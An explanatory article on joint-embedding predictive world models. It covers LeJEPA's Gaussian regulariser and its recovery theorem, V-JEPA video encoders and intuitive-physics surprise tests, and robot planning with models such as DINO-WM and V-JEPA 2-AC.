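Checking the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is hard, and the usual tests become very slow as the number of points grows. LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), replaces this problem with many easy one-dimensional ones. For each, it picks a random direction *d* and projects every representation *r* onto it, which gives a single number, d·r. The cloud is a standard Gaussian if and only if these numbers follow the standard bell curve in every direction.

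To compare a shadow with the bell curve, SIGReg uses a statistical test published by Thomas Epps and Lawrence Pulley in 1983. For *N* representations, it calculates

T(d) = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ e^(i t d·rₙ)

For a symmetrical shadow, φ(t) is the average of cos(t · d·r), and w(t) gives less weight to large values of t. The bell curve gives 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. A collapsed encoder whose shadow is all zeros gives 1 at both, so the test penalises it. A shadow with half its points at 1 and half at −1 has the same average and variance as the bell curve, but it gives 0.54 and −0.42, so the test penalises it too.

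VICReg's variance and covariance terms would miss that second failure. They would also miss a cloud shaped like an X, where the second number always equals the first or its negative. Each number can follow a perfect bell curve, and the two are uncorrelated, but when the points are projected onto a diagonal line, half of them land on zero. Balestriero and LeCun hid an X in two of 512 dimensions, and SIGReg found and unfolded it using 16 random directions at each step. It can work with so few because it draws new ones every time. Over a training run, 16 changing directions did better than thousands of fixed ones.

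The complete loss has one weight, λ, to balance prediction against shape:

L = (1 − λ) L_pred + λ · SIGReg

For images, LeJEPA takes several crops of a picture, and L_pred pulls their representations towards the average for the largest crops. LeJEPA has no predictor here, on the grounds that one is needed only when the two sides of the comparison contain different information, as when a robot acts between two frames. This method is closer to VICReg than to I-JEPA, and it brings back the comparison of altered views that I-JEPA had avoided.

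### What LeJEPA achieved

LeJEPA's main advantage is simplicity. It needed no moving average or stopped gradient, although a moving average still helped vision transformers slightly. With the recommended λ of 0.05, about 50 network designs from eight families all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The loss also tracked accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%, or about 99% after a correction for λ, so engineers can compare models without labels.

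Accuracy improved less. A LeJEPA network of the same type and size as I-JEPA's reached 79% on ImageNet, practically the same score. Balestriero and LeCun wrote that LeJEPA consistently outperformed I-JEPA when they tried the encoders on eight other image collections, but their averages are more mixed:

| Model | Parameters | Passes through ImageNet | One labelled image per class | Ten per class | All labels |
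|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with randomised prediction tasks | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

The improved I-JEPA had the highest average of the three in every column. LeJEPA came close with half the parameters and a third of the passes, which is a good result, but only for efficiency.

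After training on 11,000 pictures of galaxies, LeJEPA produced better classifiers than DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which were trained on vast numbers of ordinary photographs. A method that needs little tuning is especially useful for a laboratory with a small, specialised collection of images.

### When does the representation match the world?

A representation can avoid collapse and still mix up the information a planner needs. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that LeJEPA also avoids this second problem in one kind of world.

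Let *s* be a list of *N* numbers that fully describe the world, such as the angles of a robot's joints. The encoder never sees *s*. It sees an observation x = g(s), such as a camera image, where *g* is an unknown, possibly very complicated function that loses no information. If *f* is the encoder, the representation is h(s) = f(g(s)). In the world of the theorem, the numbers in *s* are independent and Gaussian, and each moves according to

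s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here *η* is fresh Gaussian noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, says how much of the present survives into the next moment. If the representation is also a standard Gaussian, then

E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

and the two sides are equal only when h(s) = Qs, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Minimising the prediction error therefore recovers the true variables, up to a rotation, without the encoder ever seeing them.

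The proof splits each number in the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree *k* has a correlation of ρᵏ between one moment and the next. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part and 0.81 for the quadratic part. For a cup's position, the quadratic part records how far the cup is from the middle but not on which side. A number with 70% of its variance in the linear part and 30% in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.873, which raises its contribution to the loss from 0.2 to 0.254. Any nonlinear part raises the loss, so the representation with the lowest loss is linear.

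A rotation preserves distances, so if the planner's cost is the distance between the predicted state and the goal, planning with the representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. The theorem requires the cost to stay the same under every rotation, which *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls a strong assumption. A limit on one joint doesn't satisfy it, because a rotation may spread that joint's angle over several numbers. An engineer would have to find the right combination of those numbers before setting the limit.

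### Why Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. When a world's variables are independent, have statistics that don't change over time, and receive noise that doesn't depend on the current state, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian.

Training favours whatever changes most slowly. The slowest function of a variable is the variable itself, rather than a curved version of it, only if the slope of the variable's log probability is linear, (log p)′(s) = −cs. Integrating gives log p(s) = −cs²/2 plus a constant, which is a bell curve. With any other distribution, the slowest function keeps the values in order but distorts the distances between them.

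Siddharth Ancha found a gap in the assumptions, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledged it in their November 2026 version. A Gaussian variable does not have to follow the simple rule for *s′* above. It could flip its sign at each step whenever it was between −1 and 1 and still have the same bell-curve distribution. The rule follows from the other assumptions if the world changes continuously, but if it changes in jumps, the rule is an extra assumption.

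Variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose one has a ρ of 0.99 and another a ρ of 0.9. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of about 0.98, which is still higher than the fast variable's. With room for only two numbers, the encoder will store the slow variable and its square, and lose the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues saw this in experiments. It is a serious limitation for a robot, because the table hardly moves while the falling cup moves quickly.

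### Testing the theorem

When the theorem's assumptions held, SIGReg recovered the true variables almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues measured recovery by R², the share of the variation in the true variables that a linear formula can explain from the representation. SIGReg scored above 0.999 in artificial worlds with up to 4,096 variables, although the largest needed a bigger batch. The encoders were designed to match the function that scrambled the variables, an advantage they wouldn't have with real camera images. VICReg did equally well up to 2,048 variables, so SIGReg's extra checks made no difference in these Gaussian worlds. They helped when the variables had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

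The most informative test used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian world that the theorem assumes, R² reached 0.95. They then used recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards targets. The best overall result on these was an R² of about 0.8 for each joint, using pairs of frames eight steps apart. With neighbouring frames, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, because the controller kept the wrist mostly near two positions, the shoulder could turn full circle, and the joints changed at different speeds.

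Both cases used the same arm and camera and differed only in behaviour. Klindt and colleagues concluded that data from random exploration suit this kind of training better than data from skilled behaviour. Random exploration is easy in a simulator, but it would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

The researchers also drew straight lines between the representations of 30 pairs of start and goal positions, and matched points along each line to stored pictures. The encoder trained on Gaussian data gave paths about as direct as those from the true joint angles, while the one trained on recordings gave longer, curved paths. This supports the link between linear recovery and planning, though the test involved no actions and no learned predictor.

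The same experiments qualify the claim that LeJEPA removes collapse by construction. About 36% of the Reacher runs collapsed until the researchers added batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a network. In a simpler experiment, setting λ to 0.5 produced a Gaussian representation that contained almost no information about the world. This single weight is easier to tune than a collection of devices, but the values used still varied widely. The image experiments used 0.05, the two-dimensional worlds mostly 0.001 and the very large ones 0.000001.

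### How far does the guarantee reach?

Nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's true variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues point out that sums of many small influences tend towards a bell curve, but they call such points "arguments rather than evidence". Many facts that matter to a robot are clearly not Gaussian, such as whether a door is locked or whether a hand is touching a cup.

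They also derived a limit on the error when training is imperfect:

E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here *δ* is the excess prediction loss and *ε* measures how far the representation is from having equal, uncorrelated variances. If δ is 0.01, ε is 0.05 and ρ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.067. If ρ is 0.999, as it might be for neighbouring video frames, D alone is about 5 and the limit is useless. Klindt and colleagues cite this result as reassurance that the guarantee weakens gradually when their assumptions fail. However, the proof requires the true variables to be Gaussian, so the result covers imperfect training but not cases where those variables follow another distribution.

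The proofs were checked with Lean, but the check took some standard results as given. In *Close Read*, a commentary on the paper's first version, Rice University doctoral student Yang finds the main theorem correct and illuminating. Yang considers the converse and the description "Lean-verified" weaker than they sound, because the check assumes the mathematical facts on which the proofs most depend. Since most of these facts are classical, this is more a criticism of the label than a reason to doubt the theorem.

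*Identifiability Without Gaussianity* accepts the theorem, but its abstract states that the Gaussian restriction comes from this way of training and doesn't apply to world models in general, and it proposes symbolic models instead. The abstract also states that the restriction makes a statistical model's errors grow steadily over time in any non-Gaussian system, which the theorem doesn't show. A representation that stretches a variable without losing information could still support accurate predictions if the predictor learned to allow for the stretching.

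Other researchers want more than recovery up to a rotation, because a rotation can mix variables such as a cup's position and the room's temperature. A planner can still measure distances in the mixed representation, but no single number in it gives either variable. *DSReg* (2026) is designed to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign, without reconstructing the image.

The theorem's largest gap for an agent is that it covers only the encoder. The predictor still has to learn what actions do, and no proof shows that it will. When Klindt and colleagues added a predictor in an artificial world with eight variables and no actions, R² stayed at about 0.99. They had not proved that it would, because a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a distorted representation without increasing the loss. The evidence for LeWorldModel, which combines SIGReg with a predictor of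 what actions do, therefore has to come from experiments.

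## What do these models learn from images and video?

The LeJEPA theorem doesn't cover ordinary video, so researchers have to train a JEPA on it and test the model to find out what it learns. FAIR has done this with three versions of V-JEPA, which applies the idea behind I-JEPA to video.

### V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first V-JEPA. The software cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides large regions throughout the clip. If it hid a region in only one frame, the network could copy the answer from the frame before. As in I-JEPA, the predictor estimates the representations of the hidden blocks, and a stopped gradient and a moving average guard against collapse. FAIR trained the model on about two million videos, and the largest version had 600 million parameters.

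*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept this task and enlarged almost everything else. Its largest encoder has a billion parameters. The training collection has 22 million samples and more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. That is over 60 times the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. The collection also includes a million photographs, which the software treated as videos without motion.

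For the first 240,000 training steps, the researchers used short clips of 16 frames at low resolution. For the last 12,000, they increased the resolution and used clips of up to 64 frames, or about 16 seconds. Training on the large clips throughout would have taken one graphics processor about 60 years, and the two-stage schedule cut this by a factor of about eight. (A further round of training on robot data produced V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans a robot arm's movements.)

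The changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. Training on eleven times as much video added only 1 point. The larger network added 1.5, longer training 0.8, and longer, higher-resolution clips the rest.

### Motion, anticipation and questions

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 by freezing its encoder and training a probe on each test's labelled examples. The probe has four transformer layers, so it can do much more than a linear probe.

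Something-Something v2 is a collection of short clips labelled with actions such as "throwing something" or "uncovering something". A single frame often doesn't show which action is taking place, because someone holding a lid above a pot might be about to cover it or have just uncovered it. V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% accuracy on this test. Under nearly the same procedure, the video model InternVideo2 reached 69.7% and the image model DINOv2 reached 50.7%. On ImageNet, which contains only still images, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, slightly below DINOv2's 86.1%.

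Assran and colleagues caution that the encoders learned from different data, so the scores compare whole systems rather than training methods. V-JEPA 2 also had some advantage because its training data resembled the tests. The data included unlabeled clips from Something-Something v2, and FAIR selected YouTube scenes partly for their resemblance to that collection and to Epic-Kitchens, the source of the next test. The researchers kept the test clips out of the YouTube pool, but the tests still measure performance on familiar kinds of video.

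Epic-Kitchens-100 consists of 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. The model receives a clip that ends one second before an action begins and predicts which of 3,568 actions, each a verb and a noun, comes next. Since several might reasonably follow, the model makes five predictions. The score is the share of cases in which one of them is right, averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the previous best, PlausiVL, an eight-billion-parameter system built on a language model.

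Here the predictor contributes to the result, because the probe receives the predictor's estimate of the frame one second ahead as well as the encoder's output. The wrong predictions are often plausible. When the right answer was "wash sink", the model's predictions also included "turn on water". In another case, the model predicted that the cook would put down a package of spices when it was a package of tea. Accuracy falls when the model has to predict more than one second ahead.

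V-JEPA 2 produces no words, so to test it on questions about video, the researchers connected it to a language model and trained the pair on 88.5 million images and videos with accompanying text. After extra training for the test, the combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which covers memory, abstraction, physics and meaning. It scored 76.9% on TempCompass, which covers changes over time. Both scores were the best at the time for systems of about this size. But the language model, a kind of model LeCun called a dead end, accounts for eight of the system's nine billion parameters.

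A more informative experiment changed only the frozen encoder, keeping the language model and training data the same. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven tests. Two encoders trained on captioned images scored lower, with Perception Encoder at 49.1% and SigLIP 2 at 48.1%, and DINOv2 averaged 45.7%. Assran and colleagues concluded that a video encoder can work well with a language model even if it was never trained on text.

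One of the seven tests, MVP, is particularly hard to pass by shortcuts. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), it pairs two nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, and a system must get both right. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The system with V-JEPA 2 scored 31.1%, slightly ahead of the others, and the fully trained version scored 44.5%.

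### Restoring local detail

LeCun argues for JEPAs on the grounds that they can leave out useless detail, but useful detail was also hard to read from V-JEPA 2's representations. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read information from each patch of an image. One test was to estimate the distance to each point in a room, and another, called segmentation, was to label every pixel with the type of object it belonged to. The segmentation score is the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object types. V-JEPA 2 scored 24.4%, about half of DINOv2's 49.5%.

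The researchers traced the problem to the loss, which measured errors only on hidden patches. Nothing in training encouraged the representation of a visible patch to describe that patch, so the network could use the space for facts about the whole scene. They added a loss on the visible patches too, with a weight of

λᵢ = λ / √dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance in blocks from patch *i* to the nearest hidden one. A patch four blocks away therefore counts half as much as one next to the hidden region.

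This improved the local information but made recognition much worse, possibly because a network can do well on visible patches by copying them. Applying the losses to several encoder layers, instead of only the last, reversed most of the decline in recognition. The table shows the effect of each change, starting from a V-JEPA 2 with 300 million parameters.

| Changes, added one after another | Something-Something v2 | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth error |
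|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 72.8% | 82.2% | 22.2% | 0.68 m |
| Loss on visible patches | 62.5% | 72.6% | 33.8% | 0.47 m |
| Losses at several layers | 72.1% | 80.8% | 38.6% | 0.46 m |
| 142 million images instead of 1 million | 72.6% | 81.6% | 40.8% | 0.42 m |
| Separate input layers for images and video | 72.6% | 81.6% | 41.4% | 0.42 m |
| Two billion parameters | 76.1% | 84.8% | 47.1% | 0.37 m |
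| Final stage with sharper, longer clips | 77.7% | 85.5% | 47.9% | 0.31 m |

The new training method greatly improved local detail, but the small gains in recognition came from doubling the model's size. At one billion parameters, V-JEPA 2.1 scored slightly below V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2 (76.9% against 77.3%) and on a test of anticipating actions in kitchens (38.4% against 39.7%). The two-billion-parameter version reached 40.8% on the kitchen test. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also retrained V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 on the same data and found that their average scores on questions about video were almost identical. V-JEPA 2.1 did better on PerceptionTest and worse on two tests of short movements.

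Better local detail helps models make predictions about particular objects. In one test on Ego4D, a collection of video from wearable cameras, a model must predict which object the wearer will touch next, where it is in the picture, what the wearer will do with it, and when, to within a quarter of a second. V-JEPA 2.1 scored a record 7.7 out of 100, compared with 6.0 for V-JEPA 2 and 5.7 for the best earlier system, which was designed for this task. That the record is still so low suggests how hard it is to predict even the next second or two in such detail.

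### Representations or pixels?

The main rival to V-JEPA among pixel-predicting encoders is VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in the missing pixels of a video. FAIR's DINOv2 and DINOv3 are rivals of a different kind. They learn from still images by distillation, so they don't reconstruct pixels, but they aren't JEPAs either. These results are for frozen encoders:

| Model | Parameters | Something-Something v2 | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth error |
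|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 1 billion | 56.1% | 71.4% | – | – |
| V-JEPA | 600 million | 74.3% | 80.0% | – | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 77.3% | 85.1% | 24.4% | 0.642 m |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 77.7% | 85.5% | 47.9% | 0.307 m |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 50.7% | 86.1% | 49.5% | 0.372 m |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 70.1% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 0.309 m |

For recognition with a frozen encoder, predicting representations beats predicting pixels. The first V-JEPA scored 18 points higher than VideoMAEv2 on motion and almost 9 points higher on ImageNet, with fewer parameters. The two models had different training data and probes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But I-JEPA also did worse when FAIR changed its target from representations to pixels. The advantage may be smaller when engineers retrain the whole encoder for one task, as they normally do with pixel-predicting models.

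DINOv3, which is not a JEPA, also has this advantage. It is clearly better than V-JEPA 2.1 at recognising objects and at segmentation, and slightly better at tracking an object through a video. V-JEPA 2.1 practically matches it on indoor depth with less than a third of the parameters. V-JEPA 2.1 is clearly ahead only on motion and anticipation, where one would expect training on video to help.

DINOv3's encoder learned only from still images, so its 70.1% on motion must have depended in large part on the probe relating one frame to another. DINOv3's developers gave their probe explicit information about the order of the frames, which the probe for V-JEPA 2.1 didn't have. A high score shows that the encoder kept enough information for a trained probe to produce the answer, but not that the encoder had already computed it.

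Video generators are harder to compare because their developers design them to produce pictures. Their output still contains obvious physical mistakes. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) list objects that appear or vanish without cause and collisions that defy intuition. They argue that these models learn which images tend to follow which, rather than the laws that govern the objects. But a generator could contain physical information that its pictures don't reflect, so judging it by its worst videos may be unfair.

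### Measuring surprise

Psychologists study what babies expect by showing them impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and has disappeared when the screen lifts, babies tend to look for longer than they do when the ball is still there. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for V-JEPA. The model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the representation of the next frames. The researchers then encode the real frames and measure the difference:

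surprise = ‖Pred(Enc(past frames)) − Enc′(next frames)‖₁

"Surprise" here means prediction error, and the vertical bars mean that the absolute differences are added up. In a very simplified case, a representation might have two numbers, one for the ball's position and one that is 1 if there is a ball and 0 if there isn't. Suppose the model predicts (5, 1). If the next frames give (5.2, 1), the surprise is 0.2. If the ball has vanished and they give (0, 0), the surprise is 6.

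The software repeats this along two clips that are identical except for the impossible event, and averages the results for each clip. The model is right about the pair if the impossible clip has the higher average. The test requires no probe or labels, but for each type of event the researchers used the number of past frames that gave each model its best score.

V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. Guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which can be tested the same way on its pixel predictions, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. The language models can't be tested this way, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which was impossible.

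V-JEPA did best on events involving a single object. A smaller version trained on how-to videos scored about 86% on IntPhys video pairs in which an object vanished, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it showed no reliable advantage over untrained networks when solid objects passed through each other or collided in physically implausible ways. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos or too fast for the model's frame rate.

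The type of training video mattered more than the amount. Trained on only 128 hours of how-to videos, repeated many times, V-JEPA still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right for every property. Trained on about 168 hours of Something-Something v2 clips, which show hands moving objects, it scored close to chance. Masking random patches instead of large blocks lowered scores by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 on video classification tests, so detecting an impossible event and recognising an action evidently depend on partly different things.

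Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics by predicting representations, without the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists attribute to babies. They added that their results don't rule out acquiring it through pixel prediction or language models.

### A harder test

That caution was justified. A few months later, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, published a test with realistic lighting, varied scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. It covers four principles:

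- **Permanence:** objects continue to exist when they are hidden.
- **Immutability:** they keep their shape and structure.
- **Continuity:** they move along unbroken paths.
- **Solidity:** they don't pass through one another.

Each scene has four videos, arranged so that an event possible in one setting is impossible in another. For instance, a ball should change course if a brick is in its way and roll straight on if there isn't one. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement always looks wrong.

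| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Every model was close to chance, while people got nearly everything right. V-JEPA 2 had the best overall score of any model, but this may not mean much. The held-out set contains 172 pairs, so random guessing would score between about 43% and 57% on it 19 times out of 20. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues reported the best of many runs with different settings, which makes all the models look a little better than they are.

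The results on the original IntPhys also weaken the case against generating pictures. Cosmos predicts a compressed version of the video from which it can rebuild the pixels, so Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel model. It scored 85.4%, almost the same as V-JEPA 2, so pixel prediction alone can't explain VideoMAEv2's failure. VideoMAEv2 also differs from Cosmos in learning by filling gaps rather than by predicting future frames, but that alone can't explain the failure either, because V-JEPA fills gaps too and beat both models. V-JEPA 2 did worse here than its predecessor, despite training on a much larger collection of videos.

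Bordes and colleagues think memory is a large part of the problem. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so an object hidden for longer drops out of its input. Moving cameras can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when the camera was still. The language models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

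*LikePhys* (2025) points out that the surprise test doesn't suit every video generator, because it requires a model to continue a given clip and many generators start from a written description. The paper instead tests whether a generator assigns a higher likelihood to possible videos than to impossible ones. Another solution is to train probes on a model's internal representations, as *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) did for three video generators and several encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. On IntPhys 2, all of them scored between about 55% and 68%, with the generators slightly ahead on solidity and the encoders on immutability. These scores are not evidence that predicting representations teaches a model more physics than generating video does.

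### Reading out and predicting

A probe and a surprise test can give different results because they examine different parts of the model. A probe uses labelled examples to detect any trace of the answer in the encoder's output. The surprise test uses no labels, but it works only if the predictor makes a larger error when something impossible happens. A planner also relies on the predictor, so it may be unable to use information that only a probe can find.

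*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026) reports that linear probes on a large V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with about 58% accuracy, a small but consistent advantage over VideoMAEv2 and over simple statistics such as colours and differences between frames. Probes on the same model identified which of four visual styles a video had with about 98% accuracy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one task has two possible answers and the other has four, but a video's visual style was still far easier to read from V-JEPA 2 than whether its events were possible.

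*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that surprise scores usually average the prediction error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of the clip. A high score might therefore come from a flickering shadow in the corner rather than from a ball passing through a wall. Closely matched pairs reduce this risk but don't remove it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* adds that even a well-designed benchmark can't fully separate a grasp of physics from a general ability to model how videos change over time.

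Results are clearer in simple simulated environments. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested a small JEPA in three of them, including one in which it had to push a block. The model's prediction error consistently rose when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. This is useful evidence that the model has learned how objects move in its environment, but such a jump is a much cruder violation of physics than those in IntPhys 2.

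Researchers disagree about whether training on more video would bring these models up to human performance. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* cites an attempt to train on SAYCam, recordings from cameras worn by small children, that had only limited success on IntPhys 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching may not be enough. Garrido and colleagues had raised the same possibility about V-JEPA, which predicts only as an observer and has trouble with collisions. They suggested that a system might have to handle objects itself to learn what happens when objects collide.

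## Can agents plan and act with these world models?

A robot can plan with a JEPA if the predictor takes the robot's actions as input. Since 2024, researchers have trained such predictors on recordings of simulated and real robots. The resulting planners can push a block into position, steer through a maze, or put a cup where a photograph shows it. They do best when the goal is a few seconds away. For longer tasks, they usually need intermediate goals from a person or from a second, coarser world model.

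### From a photograph to a movement

Most of these planners take their goal as a picture. Someone photographs the desired result, such as a cup at the right-hand end of a table, and the encoder turns the photograph into a representation, z_g. It does the same with the current camera image, which gives ẑ₀. The predictor then estimates what each action in a proposed sequence would do:

ẑₜ₊₁ = Pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

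The cost of a sequence of *H* actions is the squared distance between the last prediction and the goal:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

If the goal's representation is (3, 1), the squared distance to the goal is 1 for an action sequence predicted to end at (2, 1) and 0.01 for one predicted to end at (3, 0.9). A new goal, such as "the cup is on the right", needs only a new picture, not a formula.

To find a cheap sequence, most planners use the cross-entropy method, an organised form of trial and error:

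1. Draw many action sequences at random from a bell curve.
2. Predict where each one ends, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few.
4. Move the bell curve so that its centre and width match those of the sequences kept.
5. Repeat these steps several times, carry out some or all of the plan at the centre of the final curve, then look again and replan.

Suppose a cup has to move 15 centimetres to the right, and the world model predicts that it will move exactly as far as the robot pushes it. The first curve is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the planner draws pushes of −12, −3, 4, 9 and 16 centimetres. Their squared distances from the goal are 729, 324, 121, 36 and 1. The planner keeps 9 and 16, so the next curve is centred at 12.5 with a standard deviation of 3.5. If it then draws 8, 11, 12, 14 and 17, it keeps 14 and 17, and the centre moves to 15.5.

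Real planners draw far more sequences. The one in *LeWorldModel* draws 300 per round, keeps the best 30 and runs for up to 30 rounds. Each sequence takes five predictions, so the planner may run the predictor up to 45,000 times before the agent moves. It may still choose a mediocre plan, and the search gets harder as the number of possible movements grows.

LeCun made every module of his 2022 agent differentiable so that the agent could improve its plans with gradients, but random search has usually worked better. In *LeWorldModel*'s block-pushing task, the cross-entropy method, a form of random search, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the best gradient method and 26% for the simplest. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found that gradient methods did very well when an arm could move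 straight towards its goal, but badly in mazes and on recordings of real robots, where they got stuck at plans that no small change could improve. According to *WARP-JEPA*, the planner for the hierarchical H-JEPA does use gradients, but from many starting points.

### Mazes, blocks and rope

Zhou, Pan and colleagues built a planner on FAIR's image model DINOv2 in *DINO-WM* (2024). They froze the DINOv2 encoder, which rules out collapse, and trained only a predictor. They trained it on images and actions from six simulated environments, without rewards.

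The agent had to get through a maze, find the door in a wall, move a two-jointed arm into position, and push a T-shaped block to a given place and angle (a task called Push-T). Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of starting points and goals for each task. They also tested it on ten cases each of arranging a rope and sweeping loose particles into a square, and measured how far the result was from the target shape.

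| Model | Maze | Wall | Arm | Push-T | Rope error | Particle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |

DINO-WM did much better on tasks where the agent had to handle objects. But the three rival methods normally learn from rewards, and Zhou and colleagues trained them without any. TD-MPC2 depends on rewards to shape its representation, which explains its scores of zero. The table is good evidence that a planner can learn from recordings without rewards, but it doesn't show that DINO-WM would beat these methods if they were trained with rewards as usual.

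DINO-WM keeps a separate representation for each patch of the image, which preserves local detail. When Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2's single summary of the whole image instead, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. DINO-WM succeeded 82% of the time when walls and doors were in new places, but 34% of the time with new block shapes.

A frozen encoder can't adapt to the task. PLDM, which Vlad Sobal, LeCun and four colleagues introduced in 2025, instead trains the encoder and predictor together, and prevents collapse with an extended version of VICReg. It learns from recordings that don't include rewards. According to Terver and colleagues, PLDM generalised better in two-dimensional navigation than the reinforcement-learning methods its developers compared it with, especially when the recorded behaviour was poor. A planner can join pieces of different recordings. For example, if one shows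 a robot wandering from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the bedroom, the model can predict a trip from the kitchen to the bedroom, even though neither recording shows the whole route.

*Navigation World Models* (2025), by Amir Bar, LeCun and three others, applied the same kind of search to choosing routes.

### A robot arm in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues applied this kind of planning to real robots with V-JEPA 2-AC. They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The roughly 23,000 clips included failures, and the researchers gave the model no information about what the operator was trying to do. Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter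 of a second.

The researchers then ran the model on the same type of arm in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any training data there. Each robot had one cheap, uncalibrated camera. They compared the model with two others that they had also trained further on Droid. Octo is a vision-language-action model first trained on more than a million robot recordings, and Cosmos is a seven-billion-parameter video generator first trained on 20 million hours of video. Each percentage for a single laboratory comes from ten trials.

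| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

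This is an impressive result for 62 hours of robot data, although the numbers are rough. The model placed the box in 13 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 41% and 85%. It also did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, which suggests that the details of each test mattered.

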